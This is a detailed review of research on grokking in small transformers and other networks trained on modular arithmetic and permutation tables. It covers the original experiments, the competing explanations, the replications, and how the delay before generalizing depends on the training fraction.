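The form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)) may be enough for a transformer to learn an operation, but it is not necessary. Power and colleagues' network generalized on the mixed rule of division and subtraction, which cannot be written in this form. The mixed rule leaves x unchanged when y = 1. Any operation of this form with that property gives the same result when applied to x with two values of y in either order, because each application only adds a constant inside h. But dividing by 3 and then subtracting 2 gives a different result from subtracting 2 and then dividing by 3.

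*Grokking Modular Polynomials* also describes a network that can compute any polynomial in two variables, including those that ordinary training fails to learn. A small network computes each term, such as xy², by multiplying, and another network adds the results. The weights come from the formulas. With enough width, a network can therefore represent x³ + xy² + y, but training an ordinary network on the table alone fails to find such a solution. One could also train the small networks separately on multiplication and addition and then combine them, but this supplies the decomposition that an ordinary network would have to learn.

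### Pictures of the learned weights

Power and colleagues looked at the output layer of a network that generalized to see how the network had arranged its symbols. This layer contains a list of 128 numbers for each possible answer. They projected the lists onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar lists close together.

On the circle found for modular addition, neighbouring numbers differed by 8, so the sequence ran 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 96, then continued with 7 and 15. Because the modulus, 97, is prime, steps of 8 eventually reach every number from 0 to 96.

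Rotation can explain both the circle and the order of the numbers on it. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that a small transformer trained on modular addition represents numbers as rotations and adds them by combining the rotations. Suppose each increase of 1 moves a number 12/97 of the way around the circle. An increase of 8 then moves it 96/97 of the way around, almost back to where it started, so a number's nearest neighbours are those 8 above and 8 below it.

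For S5, the picture showed clusters that were cosets of a subgroup. A subgroup is a set of orderings in which combining any two members gives another member. Combining one fixed ordering with every member of the subgroup gives a coset, and the cosets divide the whole group into equal parts that do not overlap. In addition modulo 12, for instance, {0, 4, 8} is a subgroup, and its other cosets are {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. The subgroup for the S5 clusters was either one with ten members, which has the same structure as the rotations and reflections of a regular pentagon, or a version of it with the five objects relabelled. Each such subgroup divides the 120 orderings into 12 cosets.

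The network must have picked up this structure from the equations, but the pictures are only suggestive. They show selected networks. Power and colleagues saw clear structure in only some networks, more often in those trained with weight decay. t-SNE can also distort the distances between clusters, and a picture of the output layer does not show how the network computes an answer. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani later studied such arrangements in networks trained on several operations at once.

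### Training with wrong answers

Power and colleagues also tested how well a network could learn a rule when some of its training answers were wrong. They picked up to 3,000 training equations at random and replaced their answers with answers from other training equations. They kept the answers in the validation set correct.

When some training answers were wrong, every network still reached 100% training accuracy at some point, wrong answers included, and took about as long as it did with clean data. None learned the rule while ignoring the wrong answers, which was one outcome the researchers had considered. The other was that a network would fit the wrong answers and fail to generalize, because the rule plus thousands of exceptions is much more complicated than the rule alone. That happened only in part. Up to 1,000 wrong answers, which would be more than a fifth of the training set in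 the main division run, had little effect on generalization, so the network could evidently learn a general rule and memorize many exceptions at once. Larger numbers narrowed the range of training fractions at which it generalized.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) found in *To Grok or Not to Grok* that regularization can change this outcome. In their main experiments, they trained two-layer networks on half of an addition table, with random answers for 35% of the training equations. Without regularization, training and validation accuracy both came close to 100%, as in the OpenAI experiment. With enough weight decay, validation accuracy was again near 100%, but training accuracy ended near 65% because the network gave the correct sums for the equations with wrong answers, and these were counted as errors. Too much weight decay ruined performance on both sets.

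The network stored the rule and the exceptions in largely separate units. Some units had weights that rose and fell regularly from one number to the next, as in Gromov's formulas, while others had no such pattern. When Doshi and colleagues removed the irregular units first, the network lost the wrong answers it had memorized, but validation accuracy stayed high. Removing the regular units first lowered validation accuracy and left the memorized answers intact. Weight decay eliminated almost all of the irregular units.

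The two papers appear to disagree about whether regularized networks keep fitting wrong answers in the training data. Power and colleagues used a weight decay of 1 in most of their experiments, and their networks still fitted every wrong answer. In the regularized runs of Doshi and colleagues, the network first reached high accuracy on both the training and test sets, wrong answers included. Its training accuracy later dropped abruptly as it stopped fitting the wrong answers. The papers used different networks and loss functions, which may fully explain the difference. Timing could also matter, because Power and colleagues reported that their networks reached 100% training accuracy "at some point", but not whether they stayed there.

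## Why the result surprised researchers, and the first explanations offered

The result went against several expectations, some much better supported than others. The networks could memorize a thousand wrong answers, so they had ample capacity to memorize the right ones too. Power and colleagues concluded that "generalization happening at all requires a non-trivial explanation". The delay before generalization also needed explaining.

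### The expectations it broke

Once a network has memorized its training set, the training loss gives it very little gradient. If the network gives the correct answer a probability p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that answer's score (the number the network converts into a probability) has size 1 − p. At p = 0.95 this is 0.05, and at p = 0.9999 it is 0.0001. *Omnigrok* (2023), a later paper on grokking, says that an overfitted network would be expected to stay where it is without regularization, because the gradient of the training loss is almost zero. This was a weak reason to expect the weights to stop moving, since p never quite reaches 1 and Adam enlarges small gradients. A better reason for surprise was that nothing in the training loss obviously separates a network that has memorized half the division table from one that can divide, so there was little reason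 to expect further changes in the weights to turn the first into the second.

Validation accuracy at chance was a practical reason to stop training. *Learning After Overfitting*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the discovery as evidence that "we've been mistaken about the meaning of overfitting". Standard statistical learning theory mostly gives upper limits on the error on new data, and for a network with far more weights than examples, these limits are usually too loose to rule anything out. The blog post *Grokking Grokking* (2022) therefore overstated the theory by arguing that it would predict "a dismal future of eternal overfitting". Researchers had also known since the random-label experiments of 2016 that a network can fit all its training data and still generalize. But there was apparently no well-known case of a network that memorized its training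 set, scored at chance on all other data and later generalized.

Less training data normally means lower final accuracy. Power and colleagues found that, within a range of training fractions, final accuracy stayed at 100% and only the training time grew. *Learning After Overfitting* badly understated this growth, reporting that training on 30% as many examples took roughly 45% more steps. Power and colleagues had measured a 40–50% increase for each percentage point removed from the training fraction when it was around 25–30%. The usual expectation comes from data such as photographs, where almost every new example adds some information. An operation table follows an exact rule, and once the training equations are enough to determine it, more equations cannot improve final accuracy. This makes the constant accuracy less surprising, but the steep rise in training time is harder to explain.

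People were also impressed that the network inferred structure from arbitrary symbols, and Quanta Magazine called the circle of numbers "astonishing". Researchers already knew that networks could do this, because language models also receive words as arbitrary tokens and learn from their use which ones are related. This network was unusual because it had so little data to learn from, just a few thousand equations of five tokens each.

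Generalization without weight decay, as in the main division run, was probably the hardest result to reconcile with earlier beliefs. In a 2022 forum discussion, one reader reported low surprise that some machine-learning algorithm could generalize as the paper described, high surprise that such a small network could do so with regularization, and "extremely high" surprise that it could do so without regularization.

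Power and colleagues also trained networks on S5 without weight decay, using the whole training set rather than a random batch to compute the gradient at each step. Some generalization still occurred when a large fraction of the data was used for training. This is weaker evidence than the division run, because training and validation accuracy tend to rise together at such high fractions, and these networks may never have gone through a long period of pure memorization.

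### Reactions on record

"This is weird," Power told the audience at the September 2022 talk, according to Quanta Magazine. Mikhail Belkin, who helped establish double descent, told the magazine that the discovery was "very exciting and thought provoking". Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun, a doctoral student at Rice University, called grokking "very counterintuitive" in Communications of the ACM. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Vikrant Varma of Google DeepMind ranked it with double descent among the really confusing phenomena in deep learning. He added that researchers worried about AI safety had another reason to care in 2021, because the curves seemed, at least on the surface, to show a network behaving normally and then suddenly starting to generalize very differently.

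These comments may not represent the wider field, because all of them came at least a year after the workshop and Power, Humayun and Varma had worked on grokking themselves. One of the few reactions from 2021 was milder: Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, called the result "another interesting fact about neural net generalization" and admitted that he had no good theory of it.

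### Flat minima

Power and colleagues suspected that the noise in training was responsible. Because every batch is different, the weights jitter as they move. The training loss is like a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. A small jolt raises the loss a lot in a narrow valley but only a little in a wide one, so repeated jolts should tend to drive the weights out of narrow valleys and into wide ones. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had argued in 1997 that solutions in these wide valleys, or flat minima, generalize better. Roughly, weights that need not be exact take less information to describe, which makes the solution simpler.

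Power and colleagues ran a preliminary test on S5. They trained networks from different random starting weights, all for the same number of steps, chosen so that about half of them reached high validation accuracy. They then estimated the sharpness of each network's minimum with a method that Nitish Keskar and colleagues had published in 2016:

φ = 100 × (L_max − L) / (1 + L)

Here L is the training loss, and L_max is the highest loss that a search finds in a small box around the current weights. A flat minimum has a low φ. The Spearman correlation between sharpness and validation accuracy was −0.795. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so −1 would mean that the flattest network was the most accurate, the second flattest the second most accurate, and so on. The reported significance (p < 0.000014) implies a sample of about 20 networks.

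This strong correlation doesn't establish the cause. Power and colleagues suggested that grokking may happen only after the weights reach a flatter region, but they measured each network only once, at the end, so flatness could equally be a result of generalizing. A network that had merely become more confident in its training answers would also tend to look flatter, because the curvature of the loss with respect to the correct answer's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to that answer. This curvature is 0.0475 at p = 0.95 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Measuring sharpness throughout a single run would have shown whether it fell before validation accuracy rose.

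The other experiments gave the conjecture partial support. Adding noise to the gradients or the weights helped networks generalize from less data, as expected if noise drives the process. But the S5 networks trained on exact gradients had no batch noise, and some of them still generalized.

### Shah's account: a chance find

Shah guessed in his 2021 newsletter that the network finds the right function largely by chance. He reasoned that a function that memorizes the training set perfectly, with a probability of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for everything else, is very complicated, so training reaches only an approximation that gives the correct answers a probability of, say, 0.95. The function that computes the operation is much simpler, and training can easily raise that probability to 0.99. After memorizing, the network moves mostly at random through the possible functions until it comes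 close to the simple one. It then quickly settles on that function and hardly changes afterwards.

With Shah's numbers, the switch lowers the training loss from 0.051 (−ln 0.95) to 0.010 (−ln 0.99). Training accuracy is 100% before and after, so the accuracy curves would not show why the switch happened. Shah also pointed out that the biggest problem with his theory is that it suggests a larger network should mainly benefit the memorizing functions, while he expected that in practice it would favour the generalizing one.

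*Grokking Grokking*, which is explicitly speculative, describes a similar search in geometric terms. In a network with many more weights than it needs, the settings that fit every training example form a connected surface instead of isolated points. Training reaches this surface at a more or less arbitrary point, usually one that generalizes poorly, and the noise from random batches then moves the weights across it until they reach a region that generalizes well. If such regions lie near small weights, weight decay would shorten the search by keeping it there. But where the training loss is exactly zero, the gradient of every batch is also zero, so the weights would stop drifting. The drift therefore depends on the small loss that remains, which may push the weights in a consistent direction.

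A reader of Shah's newsletter raised a dilemma for one version of the random-search idea, in which training works roughly like drawing random weights until a network fits the data. If the generalizing function is simpler, and so more common among random weights, the search should find it before the memorizing one, but the networks memorized first. If it is rarer, the search should find it only briefly before returning to memorizing. Shah's account avoids the second problem because the generalizing function's lower training loss would keep the network from going back. It avoids the first only if gradient descent reaches memorizing functions more easily than random sampling would.

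### Pope's account: circuits that serve many examples

Quintin Pope (2022) argued in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that the change is gradual. His explanation concerns circuits, parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Training reinforces a circuit that memorizes a single equation only when that equation appears in a batch. In the division run this happened about once every nine steps, and the equation then contributed 1/512 of the gradient. Meanwhile, training on the other equations tends to degrade the circuit. A circuit that correctly answers many equations is reinforced by all of them, so over time it should displace circuits that serve only a few.

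Pope's smallest example has two equations. A network could store each in a separate attention head or both in the same head. Neither arrangement helps with new equations, but training reinforces the shared head twice as often, and that head recovers better from the damage done by other training examples. Pope proposed that circuits keep merging in this way until a single circuit computes the whole operation. Batch noise and weight decay would speed this up by weakening the circuits that training rarely reinforces.

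Pope found some support in the loss curves from an independent replication. Validation loss began to fall at about step 13,000, some 10,000 steps before the training loss fell any further. If the network had switched to a better function because doing so lowered the training loss, both losses should have fallen together. Shah replied that the observation was important and that his account did not predict it. He had mainly meant to explain what happened after about step 40,000, when validation accuracy began to rise. Pope also objected that Shah's sudden switch was an illusion created by the logarithmic axis. Shah granted that he had simplified, but still found the speed striking given how small the gradients are after memorization.

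The main disagreement was about whether a network can learn anything useful between memorizing the table and computing it. Shah thought that most networks probably combine shallow circuits into more general ones, and that this is why language models improve smoothly. He wanted an explanation of grokking that would not apply to them. He suggested that modular arithmetic may have only two solutions, so the network has to go directly from one to the other. Pope expected partial solutions that work for some areas of the table. Symmetric operations provide at least one, since a network can learn that order does not matter before it can add.

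Another commenter doubted that the replacement could happen gradually, because the memorizing circuits contribute to correct answers and removing them should reduce accuracy. The commenter compared this to a crystal grain in a metal, which may never merge with its neighbour because the atoms must first cross an energy barrier. Someone else suggested that a large network could contain both solutions and slowly shift weight from one to the other. The skeptic replied that this would be pruning a mixture, not turning one algorithm into another.

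Pope's post included no experiments on circuits, but he proposed measuring whether individual neurons become important for more and more answers during training. About two weeks later, he recommended the post in reply to Vivek Hebbar's question *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?* (2022), but wrote that he was not certain the hypothesis was correct. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues have since proposed a similar mechanism for language models, in which gradients shared between examples lead to solutions that generalize. They report that it helps explain how circuits emerge, though that question is broader than why a network generalizes long after memorizing.

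### The learning-rate experiments

In the comments on Pope's post, Shah suggested an experiment: raise the learning rate a hundredfold once grokking has clearly begun, and training might finish a hundred times sooner. In his explanation, the network has already found the right function by then and is slow only because its gradients are tiny, so larger steps should help. If circuits have to combine one after another, as Pope believed, there is less reason to expect such a speedup.

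Tom Lieberum tried it on modular addition with his own version of the code. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold ruined accuracy, but a tenfold increase seemed to work. He put the start of grokking at step 300. It was complete by about step 2,000 at the normal rate and by about step 450 at ten times that rate, so grokking took about 150 steps instead of 1,700. Shah called this "relatively strong evidence" for his view.

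Pope's own runs then gave a less favourable result. He trained at the normal learning rate of 0.001 for 1,000 steps and then raised it. At 50 times the normal rate, validation accuracy converged sooner than it did without the change, but at 10 times it did not converge at all. In both runs, training accuracy first fell to the level of validation accuracy, and then the two rose together for a while. The higher rate had evidently destroyed much of what the network had memorized. Shah noted that even training accuracy took longer to recover (1,000 to 2,000 steps) than to rise the first time (about 400), and he said the result counted against his explanation.

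Lieberum's addition runs also had a problem. His network reached 100% training accuracy only at step 500, so he had raised the learning rate before it finished memorizing. Validation accuracy was already close to 50% at that point. Shah recognized this as roughly the score of a network that has learned only that the order of the numbers being added does not matter. The improvement Lieberum accelerated may therefore have come partly from this shortcut.

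Lieberum then tested operations without the shortcut. On S5, raising the learning rate partway through training never worked. On modular division, small increases helped, but so did using a higher rate from the beginning. Training at five times the normal rate worked very well from the start, but switching to that rate once grokking had arguably begun destroyed the progress made so far. Ten times the normal rate failed either way. Shah concluded that you can't simply raise the learning rate tenfold once grokking starts.

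These runs were quick and informal, and the two men's programs did not behave identically, but they were enough to refute the prediction as Shah had stated it. Power and colleagues had already reported that their networks generalized only within a narrow range of learning rates, about one order of magnitude. A hundredfold increase was therefore unlikely to work whatever the cause of grokking, so its failure is weak evidence for Pope's account. Pope thought that faster convergence would not have supported either side, and he considered what he saw stranger than both explanations.

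Later work has kept parts of both accounts. Varma, Shah and their colleagues now argue, as Varma told Filan, that a generalizing circuit grows alongside the memorizing one and displaces it because it produces more confident answers for the same size of weights. This theory keeps Shah's idea about confidence but holds that the general solution develops gradually instead of being found by chance. Varma says the theory does not explain why the generalizing circuit develops more slowly. It also relies on regularization, so it does not directly explain the division run, which used no weight decay.

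### The case for less surprise

There were partial precedents. Karpathy had described a model that kept improving after he accidentally left it training, and double descent had shown that validation error can recover after overfitting. The *‘grokking (NN)’ directory* also lists a 2020 paper by Lewkowycz and colleagues on training with large learning rates, and a 2021 paper by Beyer and colleagues on the value of patience when one network learns to imitate another. Someone who knew this work had reason to distrust early stopping. But these networks improved late from an already useful level, which made them much weaker precedents than a network that started at chance would have been.

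Pope later thought he had been "way too excited" about the discovery. In a 2023 review of grokking research, he wrote that grokking was probably "a not-particularly-important optimization artifact". By then, other researchers had shown that different training settings could remove the delay, so that networks generalized almost immediately. Pope concluded that grokking comes from moderately bad settings, which cause the network to memorize at first but include some weak regularization that eventually lets it generalize. He also disliked the name, which he thought encouraged people to read too much into the curves, and suggested "eventual recovery from overfitting" instead.

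His view also makes generalization without weight decay easier to explain, because noisy batches and large steps can act as regularization. In his own experiments on modular arithmetic, he removed as much of this regularization as he could, using no weight decay, a low learning rate, exact gradients and extra numerical precision in the loss. The network did not generalize. A reader objected that he had stopped after 30,000 steps, when such a network might need one million or ten million. Pope answered that the network did generalize within 30,000 steps when trained on batches of only 50 equations. The comparison shows that noise can make generalization happen much sooner, but it leaves open whether the network without noise would eventually have generalized. *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a later online discussion, includes the related view that generalization long after memorization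 is an artifact of randomness in training and occurs only when the learning rate is high enough.

Pope's strongest point was that if the delay disappears when the settings are right, studying it may reveal little about large, carefully tuned systems. Belkin had a similar reservation, and told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything networks now do. Neither argument means that researchers should have expected the result in 2021, since the papers Pope relied on to show that the delay is avoidable were attempts to explain grokking.

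## The first replications, 2021 to early 2023

Other researchers reproduced the delay fairly easily, but few matched the published curves. Some reran the division experiment with their own code. Others used smaller networks whose inner workings they could analyze, and showed that much of the original setup was unnecessary to produce the delay.

### The code

According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, OpenAI's repository for the experiments, openai/grok, dates from 12 April 2021, the day the final workshop papers were due. The team may have made it public later. Its instructions consist of one command to install the program and one to start training, with no settings for any of the published plots.

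Charlie Snell wrote one of the earliest independent versions. RepositoryStats' *Sea-Snell / grokking* gives the repository's creation date as 17 November 2021, about seven weeks before the paper appeared on arXiv, so Snell probably worked from the workshop version. In the instructions, Snell offers only to "roughly re-create" the division plot and reports no departures from the paper.

Another programmer, teddykoker, also tried to reproduce the division plot in *Simple PyTorch Implementation of "Grokking"*, and described the default settings as the best attempt so far. The results seemed "highly sensitive to optimizer hyperparameter selection", that is, to settings such as the learning rate. This fits the narrow range of learning rates that Power and colleagues had reported. The repository has no clear date. It cites the workshop version of the paper, but other researchers were still citing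 that version in June 2022.

A third reimplementation, also undated, is by the GitHub user BendeguzToth, who trained a network on 30% of the division table modulo 97. The network passed 99% training accuracy after about 1,000 steps and grokked after about 10,000. The run published in the paper took about 100,000 steps to grok with 50% of the table, and the gap was even larger when both used the same share. BendeguzToth suspected that small differences in the settings caused the gap. Weight decay is the obvious candidate, because the reimplementation followed the defaults in the paper's appendix, which include a weight decay of 1, while the published curve comes from a run without weight decay.

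BendeguzToth also thought that the network generalized on S5 about ten times sooner than expected, but this came from misreading a data efficiency curve. The curve does not show when a network generalized within the 100,000-step budget, so generalizing after 10,000 steps is consistent with it.

### Division without weight decay

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues at Apple came closest to repeating the published run in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, which appeared in June 2022, a month after Ziming Liu and colleagues had reproduced grokking in simplified networks. The team trained the same kind of transformer on division modulo 97, using Adam without weight decay and otherwise OpenAI's default settings. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, and validation accuracy started to improve only after step 100,000, as in the OpenAI run. The validation loss also fell, rose and fell again. Since the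 team's Adam runs lasted 500,000 steps, this network apparently finished in at most half as many steps as the published one.

The 100,000-step delay returned, which supports the explanation for BendeguzToth's faster result. When Thilak and colleagues added enough weight decay, the network reached high validation accuracy quickly.

In the runs without weight decay, Thilak and colleagues also found a repeating cycle, which they called a slingshot. After memorization, the network kept lowering its training loss by making its output scores larger, which required ever larger weights in the last layer. These weights grew until the training loss suddenly spiked and the network got some training equations wrong again. The growth then paused, the outputs of the earlier layers changed rapidly, and the cycle started over. Validation accuracy typically jumped when the growth paused.

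They suspected Adam's constant ε, which is added to the denominator of every update. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a simplified version of Adam, they showed that training is guaranteed to converge if the curvature is below 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001, this limit is 0.00002 at the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 at an ε of 10⁻⁵. A small ε therefore guarantees stability only where the loss is almost flat, and elsewhere the updates may push the weights far from the minimum.

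The experiments were consistent with this. Smaller values of ε produced more slingshots and earlier grokking, while a network trained with an ε of 10⁻⁵ had no slingshots and had not generalized after 500,000 steps. But a large ε also stops Adam from enlarging tiny gradients, so the weights of a network that has memorized its training set nearly stop changing. This could also explain the failure to generalize, and changing ε cannot separate the two explanations.

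Thilak and colleagues also replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a simpler method that averages recent gradients computed on random batches. They trained the network on half the division table for 1.5 million steps, trying three learning rates. The network had no slingshots and did not generalize.

With Adam, however, the team reports slingshots and generalization on all 18 datasets in a further set of runs. These runs used training fractions from 50% to 80% and seven operations, including x² + y and x³ + y, which are not in the original appendix.

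Their own results also suggest that slingshots are not essential to grokking. In one experiment they fixed the length of the last layer's weights and inputs, so the weights could not grow. With suitable scaling of the scores, training on division was stable and validation accuracy still rose late. So they claimed only that grokking without explicit regularization happened "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots.

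### One transformer layer and other moduli

Two months later, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a study of a smaller transformer, on the AI Alignment Forum. Tom Lieberum, who also ran some of the learning-rate tests on Pope's post, had built the study's minimal setup. A longer paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed in January 2023, with Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt as additional authors.

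Their main network had one transformer layer instead of two and no layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the numbers passing through a transformer. They trained it on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the table, or about 3,830 of 12,769 equations. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, and computed every gradient on the whole training set, so each epoch was a single step.

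They trained this network from five random starting points, and it grokked each time. Memorization finished by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, and the main network generalized after about 10,000 epochs. Grokking therefore doesn't require a second transformer layer or random batches. It doesn't require slingshots either, at least with weight decay, since many of the one-layer networks grokked without slingshots. Two-layer versions showed slingshots, and the team could cause them in a one-layer network by calculating the loss less precisely.

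Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, keeping the training fraction at 30%. With a modulus of 109, the networks behaved as they did with 113. With a modulus of 53, which gives about 840 training equations, they never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but did at a weight decay of 5. With a modulus of 401, which gives about 48,000 training equations, they generalized immediately at all six strengths of weight decay tested. Cutting the training fraction did not produce a delay at this modulus either. The networks still generalized immediately at 20%, and at 5% and 10% they memorized the training data and never generalized.

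The researchers suspected that a network can memorize 840 equations with such small weights that mild weight decay gives the general rule no advantage, whereas memorizing 48,000 takes weights large enough for decay to favour the rule from the start. Grokking is clearly not unique to modulus 97, but someone who changes only the modulus may not see it.

Three further tasks did not use operation tables. In one, a transformer added random five-digit numbers. When it received new numbers at every step, training and validation loss fell together because almost no examples repeated. When it was limited to 700 examples, it grokked. The same happened with 512 examples of each of the other two tasks, which were continuing a sequence that had occurred earlier in the input and picking out the one symbol that belonged to a special set. These tests matter because the unusually regular structure of modular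 arithmetic could have caused the delay.

The paper also gives strong evidence that a grokked network has learned to add. To combine the rotations described earlier, the network converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It applies the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With only one value of w, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. For example, when w = 14 × 2π/113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1. The main network therefore added the scores for five values of w. When the researchers removed these five components from its output, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%.

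They could then look for the same components in versions of the network saved earlier in training. The components started to improve performance soon after memorization, thousands of epochs before validation accuracy rose. The network had been making steady progress while validation accuracy was flat, which supports Pope's view that the change was gradual rather than Shah's view that the network found the solution by chance.

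This setup has become standard. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes modular addition as widely used for studying grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking progress. Nanda later wrote that the work's main impact was to prove that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but added that "people often overrate it".

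### Networks without attention

Also in January 2023, Gromov, a physicist at Meta AI and the University of Maryland, simplified the setup much further. His network had two layers of weights with a squaring operation between them, and no attention. He trained it on 49% of the addition table modulo 97, using plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with no regularization. He replaced cross-entropy with the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. The network still overfitted first and generalized much later.

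Gromov's replication is the cleanest of the early ones. Once the starting weights and training equations are chosen, the run is deterministic, so the batch noise that Power and colleagues had suspected cannot explain the result. Gromov's result also shows that grokking can occur without attention, Adam, weight decay or cross-entropy. Before grokking, he saw no large increase in the weights like the one Thilak and colleagues had described. Noise and weight decay can still make grokking happen sooner, and Gromov found that regularization and adaptive optimizers such as Adam generally did.

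Plain gradient descent worked for Gromov's network, although Thilak and colleagues had tried a closely related method on their transformer and it failed. Some networks may therefore need an ingredient that others don't. The experiments differ in architecture, loss function, operation and learning rate, so they do not show which difference was decisive.

Gromov also measured how regularly his network's weights rose and fell from one number to the next. In a run with AdamW, this regularity increased from the start of training, increased faster around the time of grokking, and kept increasing after validation accuracy had reached 100%. He too found gradual progress underlying the sudden rise in accuracy, using a different network and a different measure.

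Gromov's results differed from OpenAI's on one polynomial, x² + xy + y². The OpenAI transformer had learned it relatively easily, but Gromov's network stopped at about 97% validation accuracy when trained on 73% of the table, and reached 100% only when trained on more than 95% of it. Grokking does not require attention in general, but the architecture affects which tables a network can complete.

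Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied S5 in *A Toy Model of Universality* (February 2023). Their network also had no attention; it had separate embeddings for the first and second ordering, followed by a single hidden layer. They trained it from 50 random starting points, far more than anyone else in this period, and it grokked consistently. Two of the three authors had worked on the modular addition paper and the training procedure was similar, so the study adds less independent confirmation than one might expect from 50 runs.

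The network had learned to represent each ordering as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and to combine two orderings by multiplying their matrices. Adding numbers by combining rotations is a special case of this method. Chughtai and colleagues found two sets of matrices in their main network. The simpler set assigns each ordering +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce, and the network learned it by about epoch 250. The network learned the other set, made up of 4 × 4 matrices, only around epoch 50,000.

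The gap between these dates is long, so the network already had a small part of the rule for most of its apparent plateau. This is the kind of partial solution that Pope had expected. It barely shows on an accuracy plot, because knowing whether the answer is even or odd rules out only half of the 120 possible orderings, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.8% to 1.7%.

### The results compared

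The table lists the main run from each work that reports one in enough detail. A dash means the main text gives no figure.

| Work | Task | Network | Optimizer | Training fraction | Steps to fit | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Division mod 97 | Two-layer transformer | Adam, no weight decay | 50% | Under 1,000 | Starts near 100,000, ends near 1,000,000 |
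| BendeguzToth (undated) | Division mod 97 | Two-layer transformer | AdamW, weight decay 1 | 30% | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Thilak and colleagues | Division mod 97 | Two-layer transformer | Adam, no weight decay | – | About 300 | Starts after 100,000 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Addition mod 113 | One-layer transformer | AdamW, weight decay 1, full batch | 30% | By about 1,400 | About 10,000 |
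| Gromov | Addition mod 97 | Two layers, no attention | Gradient descent, no weight decay, full batch | 49% | – | – |
| Chughtai and colleagues | S5 | One hidden layer, no attention | Similar to Nanda and colleagues | – | – | About 50,000 |

The step counts are only roughly comparable because they mark different events. For Nanda and colleagues, epoch 1,400 is the end of a phase in which training loss was falling, and training accuracy probably became near perfect much earlier. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a later rerun with the same modulus and training fraction, the network passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 136. Counting from epoch 136 instead of 1,400 would lengthen the delay from about 8,600 epochs to about 9,900. The figure for Chughtai and colleagues marks when the network learned the second set of matrices.

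The studies also disagreed about regularization. Nanda and colleagues reported that their transformers did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, while Power, Thilak and Gromov all saw grokking without any. Run length may explain much of the disagreement. The main experiments of Nanda and colleagues lasted 40,000 epochs, whereas the two division runs without weight decay showed no improvement until about step 100,000 and would also have looked like permanent failures if stopped at step 40,000.

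### What nobody had checked

By early 2023, several teams had confirmed that a network can generalize long after memorizing its training set. Only Thilak and colleagues had roughly matched the most famous curve, and even their network seems to have finished generalizing sooner than OpenAI's. The difference is modest for a process that depends on the random starting weights and strongly on the settings, but it means that only OpenAI's own run supported the factor of 1,000 between fitting and generalizing.

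Other claims in the original paper had partial support. Gromov had also found that networks fail to generalize on x³ + xy² + y, and both he and Nanda and colleagues had found that networks must train on a minimum share of the table to generalize. The original paper had suggested that networks arrange numbers on a circle, and analyses of the weights had since described how a network uses that circle.

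None of these replications tested the claim that symmetric operations need less data. Thilak and colleagues trained on both addition and subtraction, but at training fractions where every network succeeded, so their runs could not show which operation needed more data. In Gromov's network, the two operations are equivalent. None of the replications repeated OpenAI's measurement of how steeply training time on S5 rises as the training fraction falls.

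The experiment with wrong training answers also had no independent test until Doshi and colleagues took up the question later in 2023.

The link that Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported between flat minima and validation accuracy also remained a single result from one set of S5 runs. Thilak and colleagues tracked curvature during training on four operations and found that it peaked briefly around each slingshot and then settled back down. But they measured curvature only along the direction of each update, which is not the sharpness that Power and colleagues had estimated.

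## How the delay depends on the training fraction, from the first curve to 2026

Networks usually take longer to generalize when they train on less of the table. Power and colleagues measured this effect on S5. Most later experiments show an effect in the same direction, but its size varies widely.

### The S5 measurement

Power and colleagues trained their transformer on different fractions of the 14,400 equations in the S5 table. They used seven random seeds instead of their usual three and raised the limit on optimization steps from 100,000 to 500,000. For each fraction, they recorded the median number of steps needed to reach 99% validation accuracy.

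At training fractions around 25–30%, removing one percentage point of the data (144 equations) raised the median number of steps needed to generalize by 40–50%. Because these increases compound, going from 30% to 25% removes a sixth of the training data (720 equations) but multiplies the median by about 5.4 to 7.6 (1.4⁵ to 1.5⁵).

The time to reach 99% training accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and generally fell slightly as the training set shrank. Almost all the extra time needed with smaller training sets therefore came between fitting the training equations and correctly answering the held-out ones.

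Power and colleagues called this an exponential increase and reported a similar pattern on every task their networks could learn, although they gave a rate only for S5. The curve must flatten somewhere above 30%, because at 40% per point the network would generalize 1.4³⁰, or about 24,000, times faster at a training fraction of 60% than at 30%. Even if it needed the full 500,000 steps at 30%, it would need only about 20 at 60%, too few to fit the training set.

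### Why large fractions remove most of the delay

As the training fraction grows, the time to generalize falls steeply while the time to fit the training set stays the same or rises. Eventually the two times meet, and the network learns the rule about as soon as it could have memorized the equations, so its training and validation accuracy rise together.

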